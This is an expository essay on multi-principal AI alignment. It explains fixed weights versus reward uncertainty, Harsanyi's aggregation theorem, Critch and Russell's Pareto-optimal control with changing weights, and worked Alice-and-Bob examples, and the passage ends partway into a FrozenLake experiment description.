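# Reward Uncertainty and Compromise Between Principals with Conflicting Goals

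## One agent, several principals

An AI agent that works for several people will eventually face a choice on which they disagree. For example, two people who share a household assistant may want it to do different things with its one free afternoon. Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, and *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the same terms to AI systems. A principal can be a person, a company or a state. An agent can behave in only one way at a time, so its design has to determine how much of one principal's goal to give up for another's.

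The usual way to have one agent serve several principals is to weight their interests. The designer decides how much each principal counts, and the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted total. Another approach leaves the agent uncertain about which goals it should serve. It assigns probabilities to several candidate goals, revises them as evidence comes in, and chooses behaviour that makes sense given its uncertainty. The hope is that an agent unsure between two goals will not sacrifice either entirely. Work on this idea draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards), social choice theory (the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision), and philosophical work on how to act when unsure which moral view is right.

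### Alice, Bob and three plans

Alice and Bob share an assistant that has one day to work. Under plan X, it spends the whole day on Alice's work, which is worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Under plan Y, it spends the whole day on Bob's work, which is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Under plan Z, it splits the day between them, which is worth 6 to each. This is more than half of 10 because the first few hours of help are the most useful. In a variant, the assistant loses time switching between the two jobs, so plan Z is worth only 4 to each.

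The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The reward function scores states or actions by how much a principal values them. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, possibly at random. The return of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and another of 1 at the next step add up to 1.9.

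Adding principals adds reward functions but leaves the world unchanged. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a "world model", which is a Markov decision process without its reward function, and adds one private reward function for each human. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) describes a similar set-up in which each step yields a list of rewards instead of a single number. In both, a policy has one return per principal, so X earns the pair (10, 0). Such pairs often have no natural order. For example, X is better than Z for Alice but worse for Bob.

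Many methods also assume that a reward function is a weighted sum of features of the world, such as cakes baked or hours spent. A policy's feature expectations are the average amounts of these features it produces. Together with the weights, they determine the policy's return.

### The frontier

The agent can also pick one of several policies at random at the outset, with fixed probabilities, and follow it to the end, as in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Each principal's expected return is then the average of their returns from those policies, weighted by the probabilities. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives Alice ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and Bob the same. A three-quarters chance of X and a quarter chance of Z gives Alice 9 and Bob 1.5.

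With Alice's return on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, X lies at (10, 0), Y at (0, 10), and Z at (6, 6), above the straight line joining X and Y. Mixtures of the three fill the triangle between them. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy helps one principal without hurting another, and the frontier is the set of points that Pareto-optimal policies reach. Here it has two straight edges that meet at Z. From X to Z, Alice loses 4 and Bob gains 6, and from Z to Y, Alice loses 6 and Bob gains 4. For a setting that trades a decision-maker's utility against fairness, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves the general result that chance mixtures of deterministic policies reach every point on the outer edge.

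In the variant, Z drops to (4, 4), below the line from X to Y, and the coin toss at (5, 5) is better for both principals. The frontier is then the straight line from X to Y. If the agent may not toss coins, Z is Pareto-optimal again, because switching to X or Y would help one principal but harm the other.

A reasonable objection to the coin toss is that it is fair only until the coin lands. Afterwards one person has 10 and the other has nothing. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) compare a policy that gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half with one that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They prefer the second policy because they want fairness in each episode, not just on average. In the variant of the Alice and Bob example, that preference would favour Z over the coin toss, even though Z lowers each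 person's expected reward by 1. The conflict is easier to resolve when the choice is repeated. Fan and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys dessert for a household with competing tastes and takes into account who got their favourite in earlier weeks. Such an assistant could alternate between X and Y, giving Alice and Bob an average of about 5 a day each without relying on chance.

### What the numbers can and cannot mean

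Alice's reward function has no natural unit or zero. Tripling all her numbers or adding 7 to each changes none of her choices, including choices between gambles. In the main example, she is indifferent between Z and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. After tripling, both are worth 18 to her.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a precise version of this for Markov decision processes. Preferences over gambles determine a reward function except for its scale, its values on transitions the agent can never reach, and shifts of reward between steps that are defined by a potential Φ, a number attached to each state. After such a shift, moving from state s to state s′ earns the old reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. With discounting,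 the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it on the next step, so only the starting state's potential affects the total. If every starting state has the same potential k, every policy's return falls by k and the ranking of policies does not change.

Alice's attitude to gambles determines where Z lies between her worst plan and her best, which is 60% of the way up in the main example and 40% in the variant, but it gives no information about how her 10 compares with Bob's 10.

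### Three ways to score a compromise

A social welfare function turns the principals' returns into one score. The three most common are the sum, the minimum (the worst-off principal's return) and the product. Philosophers and economists link the sum with utilitarianism, the minimum with egalitarianism, and the product with John Nash's theory of bargaining. Fan and colleagues take the nth root of the product for n users, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

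| Policy | Returns (Alice, Bob) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Z, main example | (6, 6) | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Z, variant | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 |

With these numbers, Z comes first in the main example under all three scores. In the variant, X, Y and the coin toss tie under the sum and Z comes last, while under the minimum and the product the coin toss comes first and Z second. Fan and colleagues use almost the same figures to argue against the sum, since with equal weights it ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4) even though the second user gets nothing. Moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the sum unchanged but raises the product, as long as the amount moved is less than the gap between them.

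Agreement on Z in the main example depends on the scale and zero point of each person's numbers. Tripling Alice's numbers doesn't change what she wants, but the sum then gives X a score of 30 and Z only 24. The product still ranks Z first, and Fan and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale among its advantages. But adding 10 to each of Alice's numbers makes the product rank Y first, with 100 against 96 for Z. Anyone who uses the product therefore needs an agreed zero point, such as what each person would have without the assistant. The minimum depends on both the scale and the zero point.

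Fixed weighting multiplies each principal's utility by a weight chosen in advance, then adds the results. With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, X scores 7 and Z scores 6. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to chatbots and similar assistants that serve several users at once. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with externally set weights, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on such tasks, including one in which a chief executive and an engineer give incompatible orders. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, which had the best overall average, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. These figures measure how well a model obeys a priority rule that someone else wrote,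 not whether the rule strikes a good compromise, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

### How an agent learns what someone wants

So far the payoffs have been common knowledge. A real assistant would have to work them out, and the two best-known sources of evidence are demonstrations and comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes a person's behaviour and infers which reward function would make it sensible. With comparisons, the person chooses between two possible courses of action.

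Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as the same kind of evidence. A person chooses from a set of options and tends to choose the more rewarding ones, with some errors. For a comparison the set has two members. For a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done instead, which the agent has to guess, and it may guess wrong. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. If r is a candidate reward function and c the option chosen, the agent's updated probability for r is

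P(r | c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option: at zero the choices are random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. The distribution that results is the reward posterior, the agent's probabilities over reward functions after it has seen the evidence.

Suppose the assistant knows what X and Y are worth to Alice but thinks Z is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4 to her. It asks whether she would rather have Z or a coin toss between X and Y, which is worth 5 to her. With β = 1, she picks Z with probability 0.73 if it is worth 6 and 0.27 if it is worth 4. If she picks Z, the assistant's probability that Z is worth 6 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Two more answers like this raise it to 0.95, if her errors are independent.

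If the assistant had only asked Alice to rank the plans, and she had made no mistakes, it would have learned that she prefers X to Z and Z to Y, but not whether Z is worth 6 or 4. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Errors can supply the missing information. At β = 1, Alice would choose X over Z about 98.2% of the time if Z is worth 6 and 99.8% if it is worth 4, so a very long record of her choices would show which value is right. This works only if the assistant has the right model of how she errs, and people's mistakes rarely follow a formula that closely.

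### What the agent may be uncertain about

An assistant could learn exactly what Alice and Bob each want and still not know which plan to carry out. Korinek and Balwit separate the problem of identifying a principal's goals and building them into a system from the problem of deciding who the principal is, the operator alone or everyone the system affects. In their example, a developer's recommendation model keeps users engaged, as he wants, but also increases political polarisation. He finds out and changes nothing. More data about his wishes would not help, because the open question is how much other people's interests should count.

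By comparison, *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman, also called Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but give in at weak moments. Only one person's wishes are at stake, and the agent is unsure what they are.

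Both sorts of doubt can be expressed as credences, where a credence is the probability an agent assigns to a given reward function being the one it should serve. An agent can split its credence evenly between "cake" and "toast" as guesses about what one woman wants, or between Alice's reward function and Bob's. The two cases are easy to confuse because the arithmetic that follows may be identical, but they differ in at least two ways. First, the agent can learn whether the woman at the café wants cake from her further choices, but Alice's choices can't reveal whether she should count for more than Bob. To settle that, the agent would have to look to an instruction, a contract or a moral argument. Second, assigning probabilities this way assumes that only one candidate is correct. This assumption fits Alice and Bob less well than it fits two guesses about one person, because Alice and Bob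 both exist with their own wants, and serving both is a good answer to the question of whom to serve. Fickinger and colleagues separate the two problems in their model. The robot has to infer each human's reward function, while the social welfare function that combines them comes from outside.

Would uncertainty about what Z is worth to Alice and Bob, or about which of them to serve, ever lead their assistant to a better choice among X, Y, Z and their mixtures than well-chosen fixed weights would? Fixed weights are a strong alternative because, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, as Critch and Russell report it, a Pareto-optimal policy for principals who share the same beliefs maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Uncertainty, however, gives an agent a reason to ask questions and keep its options open. Researchers study this possibility in assistance games, which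 are models where a robot serves a person whose reward it does not yet know.

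## When reward uncertainty is the same as fixed weights

Suppose the assistant is unsure whether to serve Alice or Bob. It can't ask questions, and nothing it sees before the end of the day will help it decide. It will then behave exactly like an assistant with fixed weights.

To see why, let the assistant give credence p to Alice's reward function R_A and credence 1 − p to Bob's, R_B. Write J_A(π) and J_B(π) for the returns of a policy π under each. The assistant's expected return from π is then

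p · J_A(π) + (1 − p) · J_B(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (p · R_A + (1 − p) · R_B) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t and the expectation over everything that might happen under π. The two sides are equal because the course of events depends on what the assistant does and not on whose reward function is the right one. It can therefore average the two rewards at each step and add up the results, or add up each person's rewards and average the totals. An agent with fixed weights of p for Alice and 1 − p for Bob maximises the same quantity. The two agents rank every policy in the same order, and nobody watching them work could tell which was which.

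The same reasoning applies to any number of candidate reward functions, so only their average matters. Suppose the assistant again thinks plan Z is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4 to Alice. If it can't find out which, it acts as if Z were worth exactly 5 to her. Uncertainty about the weights also averages out. If the assistant thinks the weights are equally likely to be 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for the other principal, or the reverse, it gives each of them a weight of one half.

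### Which plan the assistant picks

Plan X is worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, so it scores 10p. Plan Y scores 10(1 − p). Plan Z is worth 6 to each, so it always scores 6. Z beats X when p is below 0.6 and beats Y when p is above 0.4. In the variant, Z is worth only 4 to each, so it always scores 4.

| Credence in Alice's reward (p) | X | Y | Z | Choice, main example | Choice, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
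| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Y | Y |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Y or Z | Y |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Z | X or Y |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | X or Z | X |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | X | X |

Mixtures add little, because a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores and so can at most equal the score of its best part.

In the main example, the assistant compromises when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise one person gets everything. Bob gets 6 at p = 0.59 and nothing at p = 0.61. In the variant, the assistant never chooses Z, whatever the value of p, because the better of X and Y always scores at least 5. At p = 0.5 it is indifferent between X, Y and every mixture of the two. A coin toss would give Alice and Bob 5 each in expectation, but the assistant has no reason to prefer the toss to working for Alice all day.

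So the hope that an unsure agent will not sacrifice anyone's goal entirely is only partly right. An assistant certain of the 0.7/0.3 weights, or of the reverse, would give one person the whole day, while an assistant that considers both equally likely picks Z. But it picks Z because Z is a good compromise, and a designer who set both weights to one half would get the same result.

### Harsanyi's theorem

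The identity shows that credences act as weights. It leaves open whether an agent that serves several people should have weights at all. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that it must, if it is rational and respects unanimous preferences. His theorem is about an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give it three premises:

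1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. This is the Pareto principle.

The version in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses four axioms. Completeness requires a ranking of any two lotteries, and transitivity requires these rankings to form a single order. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that they would outweigh others however small their probability. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others leaves their order unchanged.

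Given the three premises, the observer ranks any lottery L by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities,

W(L) = a₁U₁(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L) + b,

with every weight a₁ to aₙ positive. Harsanyi's original version used only the first half of the Pareto principle, which allows weights of zero or below.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof with fruit, and it carries over to Alice and Bob. The assistant could do half a day's work for Alice and then stop, which is worth (6, 0), or half a day's work for Bob, worth (0, 6), or nothing at all, worth (0, 0). Now compare two lotteries. In the first, a coin decides between Z and a day of idleness, so either both people get 6 or both get 0. In the second, the coin decides who gets the half day of work, so one gets 6 and the other 0. Each person has an even chance of 6 in both lotteries and is indifferent between them. By the Pareto principle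 the observer is too. If the observer's value for (0, 0) is zero, it follows that

W(6, 6) = W(6, 0) + W(0, 6).

Alice is also indifferent between half a day's work for certain and a 60% chance of a full day, and Bob gets nothing either way. So W(6, 0) is 0.6 times W(X), the observer's value for X. By the same argument, W(0, 6) is 0.6 times W(Y). Z is therefore worth 0.6 · W(X) + 0.6 · W(Y), which is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Alice's weight is W(X)/10, and Bob's is W(Y)/10. The theorem guarantees that these weights exist, but the argument doesn't determine how W(X) compares with W(Y), so the observer has to set the size of the weights on some other basis.

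### Objections to the theorem

Someone who cares about equality will reject the first step of that proof. Whichever way the coin lands, Alice and Bob end up equal if it decides between Z and idleness, but unequal if it decides who gets the half day. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject a Pareto principle that depends only on people's prospects before the coin lands.

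In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) attacked the second premise instead. Suppose the observer thinks X and Y are equally good. By independence, replacing half a chance of X with half a chance of Y makes the prospect no better or worse, so a coin toss between them is as good as X for certain. Yet the toss seems fairer than X, because it gives Bob a chance.

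Defenders of the theorem can answer that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is a different experience for Bob from never having had a chance, and if he minds the difference, his utilities should reflect it. For an AI agent, the state of the world then has to include a record of whether there was a toss, so that the weighted sum can favour the toss without violating independence. Without that record, an agent that strictly prefers tossing to X faces X for certain once the coin comes up for Alice. It will therefore prefer to toss again, unless it can bind itself to the first result.

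A much longer dispute is about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Harsanyi thought it did. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the utilities in the theorem come from people's choices between gambles and need not measure how well off they are. Alice might accept half a day's work instead of a 60% chance of a full day because the first hours help her most, or because she dislikes risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if utility differs from well-being, adding utilities can lead to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2. Adding utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being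 is 10 in both cases.

Harsanyi's defenders have two main replies. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no definite numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to supply one, and she calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start from a ranking of riskless options and consider extending it to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. On a separate point, Greaves concedes that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being, not the equal weights that utilitarians want.

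For someone designing an assistant, this dispute matters less than Diamond's objection, because the assistant's choices depend on the utilities and the weights, whatever philosophers call the total. But a designer who sets both weights to one half can't conclude from the theorem alone that this treats Alice's and Bob's well-being equally.

### Weights as the odds of a coin

Critch and Russell derive weights without assuming anything about how the agent ranks lotteries. They assume only that the agent can choose at random between policies at the outset, and that the policy it ends up with is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own expectations. By their Polytope Lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal for two principals if and only if it maximises w₁ times the first principal's expected utility plus w₂ times the second's, for some non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1.

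The proof is geometric. The achievable pairs of returns form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, like the triangle of X, Y and Z. At any point on its outer edge one can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. At Z in the main example the line can tilt between the two edges that meet there, which is why any weight for Alice from 0.4 to 0.6 will do. (The lemma needs a small repair when a weight is zero. An agent that gives Bob no weight is indifferent between X and a plan that is just as good for Alice and better for Bob, so it might pick X even though X would no longer be Pareto-optimal.)

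A designer who agrees with Diamond that the coin toss is fairer can build an assistant that maximises the product of the two expected returns, and in the variant it will choose the toss. By the lemma, some weights must rate that choice as at least joint best. Weights of one half each rate it as joint best, and the designer's fairness rule breaks the tie. The only option in the variant that no weights support is Z, which is worse for both people than the toss.

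Critch and Russell then turn the weights into probabilities. They describe each principal's view of the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. Each description includes that principal's utility function and beliefs about how the world works. They combine the two problems into one that begins with a coin toss. The agent faces the first principal's problem with probability w₁ and the second's with probability w₂, and it never sees the result of the toss. By their Mixture Lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals if and only if it is optimal for this combined problem for some w₁ and w₂.

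This is the converse of the identity at the start of the section, where an agent with credences behaved as if it had weights. Any agent that serves its principals without waste behaves as if it were unsure whose problem was real. If the principals share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to whatever the agent sees, so its observations give no evidence about whose problem is real and the odds don't change. Critch and Russell obtain Harsanyi's formula as this special case.

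Harsanyi had also used this kind of uncertainty in a second argument. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer maximises expected utility, they rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. With two people, the observer is an agent with p = 0.5. The online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi thought the equal weights followed from rationality, without any further ethical assumption.

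Mongin and Pivato doubt this. The equal chances come from an old rule that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely, which critics have challenged almost since it was proposed. If observers form their own probabilities instead, they arrive at different weights, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one observer's weights to another's. The probabilities also depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Tripling Alice's utilities while keeping p at 0.5 has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and raising p to 0.75. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) links this scaling problem to a criticism of Harsanyi by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik.

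### Conflict is not ignorance

The coin in the Mixture Lemma is a mathematical device, and the agent can never find out how it landed. Problems arise if a designer takes the coin literally and builds an assistant that tries to discover whose reward function is the true one.

Suppose the assistant starts at p = 0.5 and treats every answer as a clue to a single correct reward function. It uses the previous section's formula for noisy choices with β = 0.1, which treats people as fairly unreliable. Alice says that she prefers X to Y. That answer has probability 0.73 if her reward function is the correct one and 0.27 if Bob's is, so p rises to 0.73. X now scores 7.3 against 6 for Z, and Bob loses his half of the day. If Bob then says he prefers Y, p returns to 0.5 and the assistant goes back to Z. If Alice then repeats her answer, she gets the whole day again. The outcome depends on who has spoken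 more often, though nobody has learned anything new, since Alice always wanted X and Bob never disputed that she did.

It is a mistake to treat Alice's answer as evidence about whether Bob counts. An assistant can avoid this by inferring each person's reward function separately, which lets it leave the weights unchanged. But if p never changes with the evidence, the assistant is using fixed weights, and it is hard to see what calling them credences adds. If p does change, one person can lose their say because the other supplied more evidence.

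In intermediate cases, the assistant may really be unsure how much each person should count, perhaps because it hasn't seen the contract under which they hired it. If the contract turns out to give Alice sole use on weekdays, p should rise and Bob has no complaint. The objection applies when the agent already knows what everyone wants and each of them has a legitimate claim, so it doesn't apply to guesses about a single person, such as the woman with the toast and the cake.

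*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) helps tell these cases apart. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, they disagree about a fact, and an AI system should treat their opinions as evidence, which Robinson calls an epistemic solution. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact about which is better, and the system should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreements are harder, as when Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity and Fred thinks they don't. The system could treat their views as evidence of the moral truth, look for a compromise, or apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore the details of their disagreement. Robinson argues that the choice should depend on moral risk.

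Alice and Bob's dispute over the free day is like the one about the holiday, so it calls for a compromise. It would become a moral disagreement if Bob argued that the person with the more urgent work deserves the help and Alice argued that the person who paid more does. An assistant could then reasonably have credences about which principle is right, and Alice's and Bob's opinions might count as evidence. If the assistant can learn nothing more, the identity still holds, with those credences as the weights. An assistant 65% sure that the person who paid more deserves the help would give Alice, who paid more, the whole day.

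### Should an assistant aggregate preferences at all?

Everything so far assumes that serving several people means combining their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people those systems affect should negotiate the norms.

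They have several reasons. The preferences that people report may not reflect their welfare, or what it would be acceptable to do to others. People may have no settled way to trade one value off against another, so a single utility number for each outcome can misdescribe them. Training methods also tend to mix up judgements about whether a response meets some standard with people's overall preferences. Finally, a single total for all of humanity fits badly with the many different jobs people want AI systems to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many systems, each with its own norms. For example, a household might agree that the assistant works for Alice and Bob on alternate days, without either of them having to put a number on their preferences.

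The obvious reply comes from Harsanyi's theorem. If the assistant's choices satisfy the axioms and respect the Pareto principle, then it acts as if it had weights, even if nobody wrote them down. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, the axioms are so basic that people should give up the intuition that an AI's utility function needs an extra term for equality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that rational agents need not satisfy those axioms. For instance, an assistant with incomplete preferences may decline to rank X against Y. The post's conclusion also seems overconfident, because Diamond's example is an intuition about one of the axioms, and it isn't obvious why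 we should give up the intuition rather than the axiom.

Another reply is that negotiating norms still leaves a conflict to resolve, because Alice may want a norm that favours whoever booked first and Bob one that favours whoever has a deadline. Robinson makes a similar point about using the principles that people would accept under idealised conditions, since people can disagree about which conditions to use and what would follow from them. This objection seems right, but it doesn't defeat the proposal to negotiate norms. It may well be easier to agree on a rule for alternating days than on how much Alice's work matters compared with Bob's. A norm can also settle things that preferences can't, such as whether an assistant should help one member of a household read another's messages. When the norms leave several acceptable plans, the assistant still needs weights or something equivalent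 to choose between them.

### What the identity assumes

Credences are equivalent to fixed weights only if the assistant expects no evidence that could change its choice. If it could ask the woman at the café whether she wanted cake or toast before ordering, it could serve her the right one, whereas an agent that gave the two fixed weights would have no reason to ask. The equivalence also takes p as given, so it still holds when the assistant has misread the evidence and acts on the wrong weights.

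Reward uncertainty is the same as fixed weights only if the assistant maximises only expected return. An assistant that maximised the worst-case return would choose Z in the main example at any credences strictly between 0 and 1. Alice's and Bob's rewards must also be on a common scale, or p has no definite meaning as a weight. Their reports must be honest too, but Alice has a motive to exaggerate if she knows that pushing p above 0.6 would get her the whole day.

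The Polytope and Mixture Lemmas also require that the assistant can randomise. If it can't, Z is Pareto-optimal in the variant even though no weights select it. The weights stay fixed as the assistant observes the world only if Alice and Bob agree on how likely each plan is to lead to each result.

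## Principals who hold different beliefs

People who share an agent often disagree about facts as well as goals. When they do, an agent that never changes the weight it gives each person's goals can miss a policy that everyone would have preferred. Critch and Russell prove that an agent is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own expectations only if, as evidence comes in, it gives more priority to whoever predicted that evidence better.

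### The cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will decide who gets it. To each of them, no cake is worth 0, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is. But Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks. The robot will see the cake before serving it.

If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, because he thinks green is 90% likely. Both prefer this policy to splitting, although it is effectively a bet on the cake's colour.

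A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it always scores 20, whatever the cake's colour. The robot therefore gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Bob would still never get more than half. Likewise, at exactly 1/3, Alice would never get more than half. Every fixed r therefore leaves at least one of them expecting 20 or less.

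The robot can settle the bet by updating its weights based on what it sees. It starts with a weight of 0.5 for each person and multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, this gives 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1.

| What the robot has seen | Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
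|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5, 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Red cake | 0.9, 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green cake | 0.1, 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The starting weights need not be equal, since any weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (about 0.18 and 0.82) leads to the same policy. If her starting weight is 0.9, she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one, so she expects 29 and Bob expects 18.

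The bet is better than splitting the cake only if the disagreement is large enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, each would expect 18 from the bet. A robot that started with equal weights would move to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob after seeing a red cake, and at those weights it would still split the cake.

### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

Critch and Russell's general result covers an agent that makes many observations and takes many actions. Let h be the agent's history at some step, made up of its observations o and its past actions a. Write P₁(o | do(a)) for the probability that the first principal gives to those observations if the agent takes those actions. The "do" means that the actions are simply given and don't count as evidence about anything. Write E₁[U₁ | h, b] for the first principal's expected utility, by that principal's own beliefs,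 if the agent now takes action b and follows its policy afterwards. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the agent always picks an action b that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁[U₁ | h, b] + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂[U₂ | h, b].

The agent uses Alice's beliefs to estimate what an action is worth to Alice, and Bob's beliefs to estimate what it is worth to Bob. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by how well that person predicted everything the agent has seen so far.

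The proof uses the Mixture Lemma, which turns the two principals' problems into one problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. An optimal policy for a single problem must choose the best action after every history that can arise. At history h, the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, so the value of an action is the probability of the first principal's problem times E₁, plus the probability of the second's times E₂. By Bayes' rule, the first probability is proportional to w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) and the second to w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)). Substituting these gives the formula, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect which action is best.

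If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

This is consistent with the Polytope Lemma, which uses constant weights even when beliefs differ. The lemma's weights apply to each principal's evaluation of a whole policy before the cake arrives. The weights that change are the ones the robot uses to decide who gets the cake after seeing it.

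In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) considers interpreting the changing weights as learning whose utility function is right, but finds this a bit unnatural. A red cake is evidence that Alice was right about the colour, but it isn't evidence that she deserves the cake. She gets it because both principals wanted the bet.

The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that ignores Bob completely is still Pareto-optimal, and that neither person will accept a policy that is worse for them than their best alternative without a deal.

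Small disagreements can have a large effect if the agent acts many times. Suppose the robot serves a cake every day, and Alice thinks each one has a 60% chance of being red while Bob thinks 50%. Each red cake multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each green one by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If 21 of the first 35 cakes are red, the odds reach just over 2 to 1, and Alice gets the whole 35th cake. After 100 cakes, 60 of them red, the odds are about 7.5 to 1, and Bob gets nothing unless a run of green cakes follows.

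### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It treats its task as the single combined problem from the Mixture Lemma, with the current weights as its probabilities for how the coin landed, so an ordinary planning algorithm can find the policy.

The environment is a modified version of FrozenLake, a grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west to reach a goal. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second principal wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't intend.

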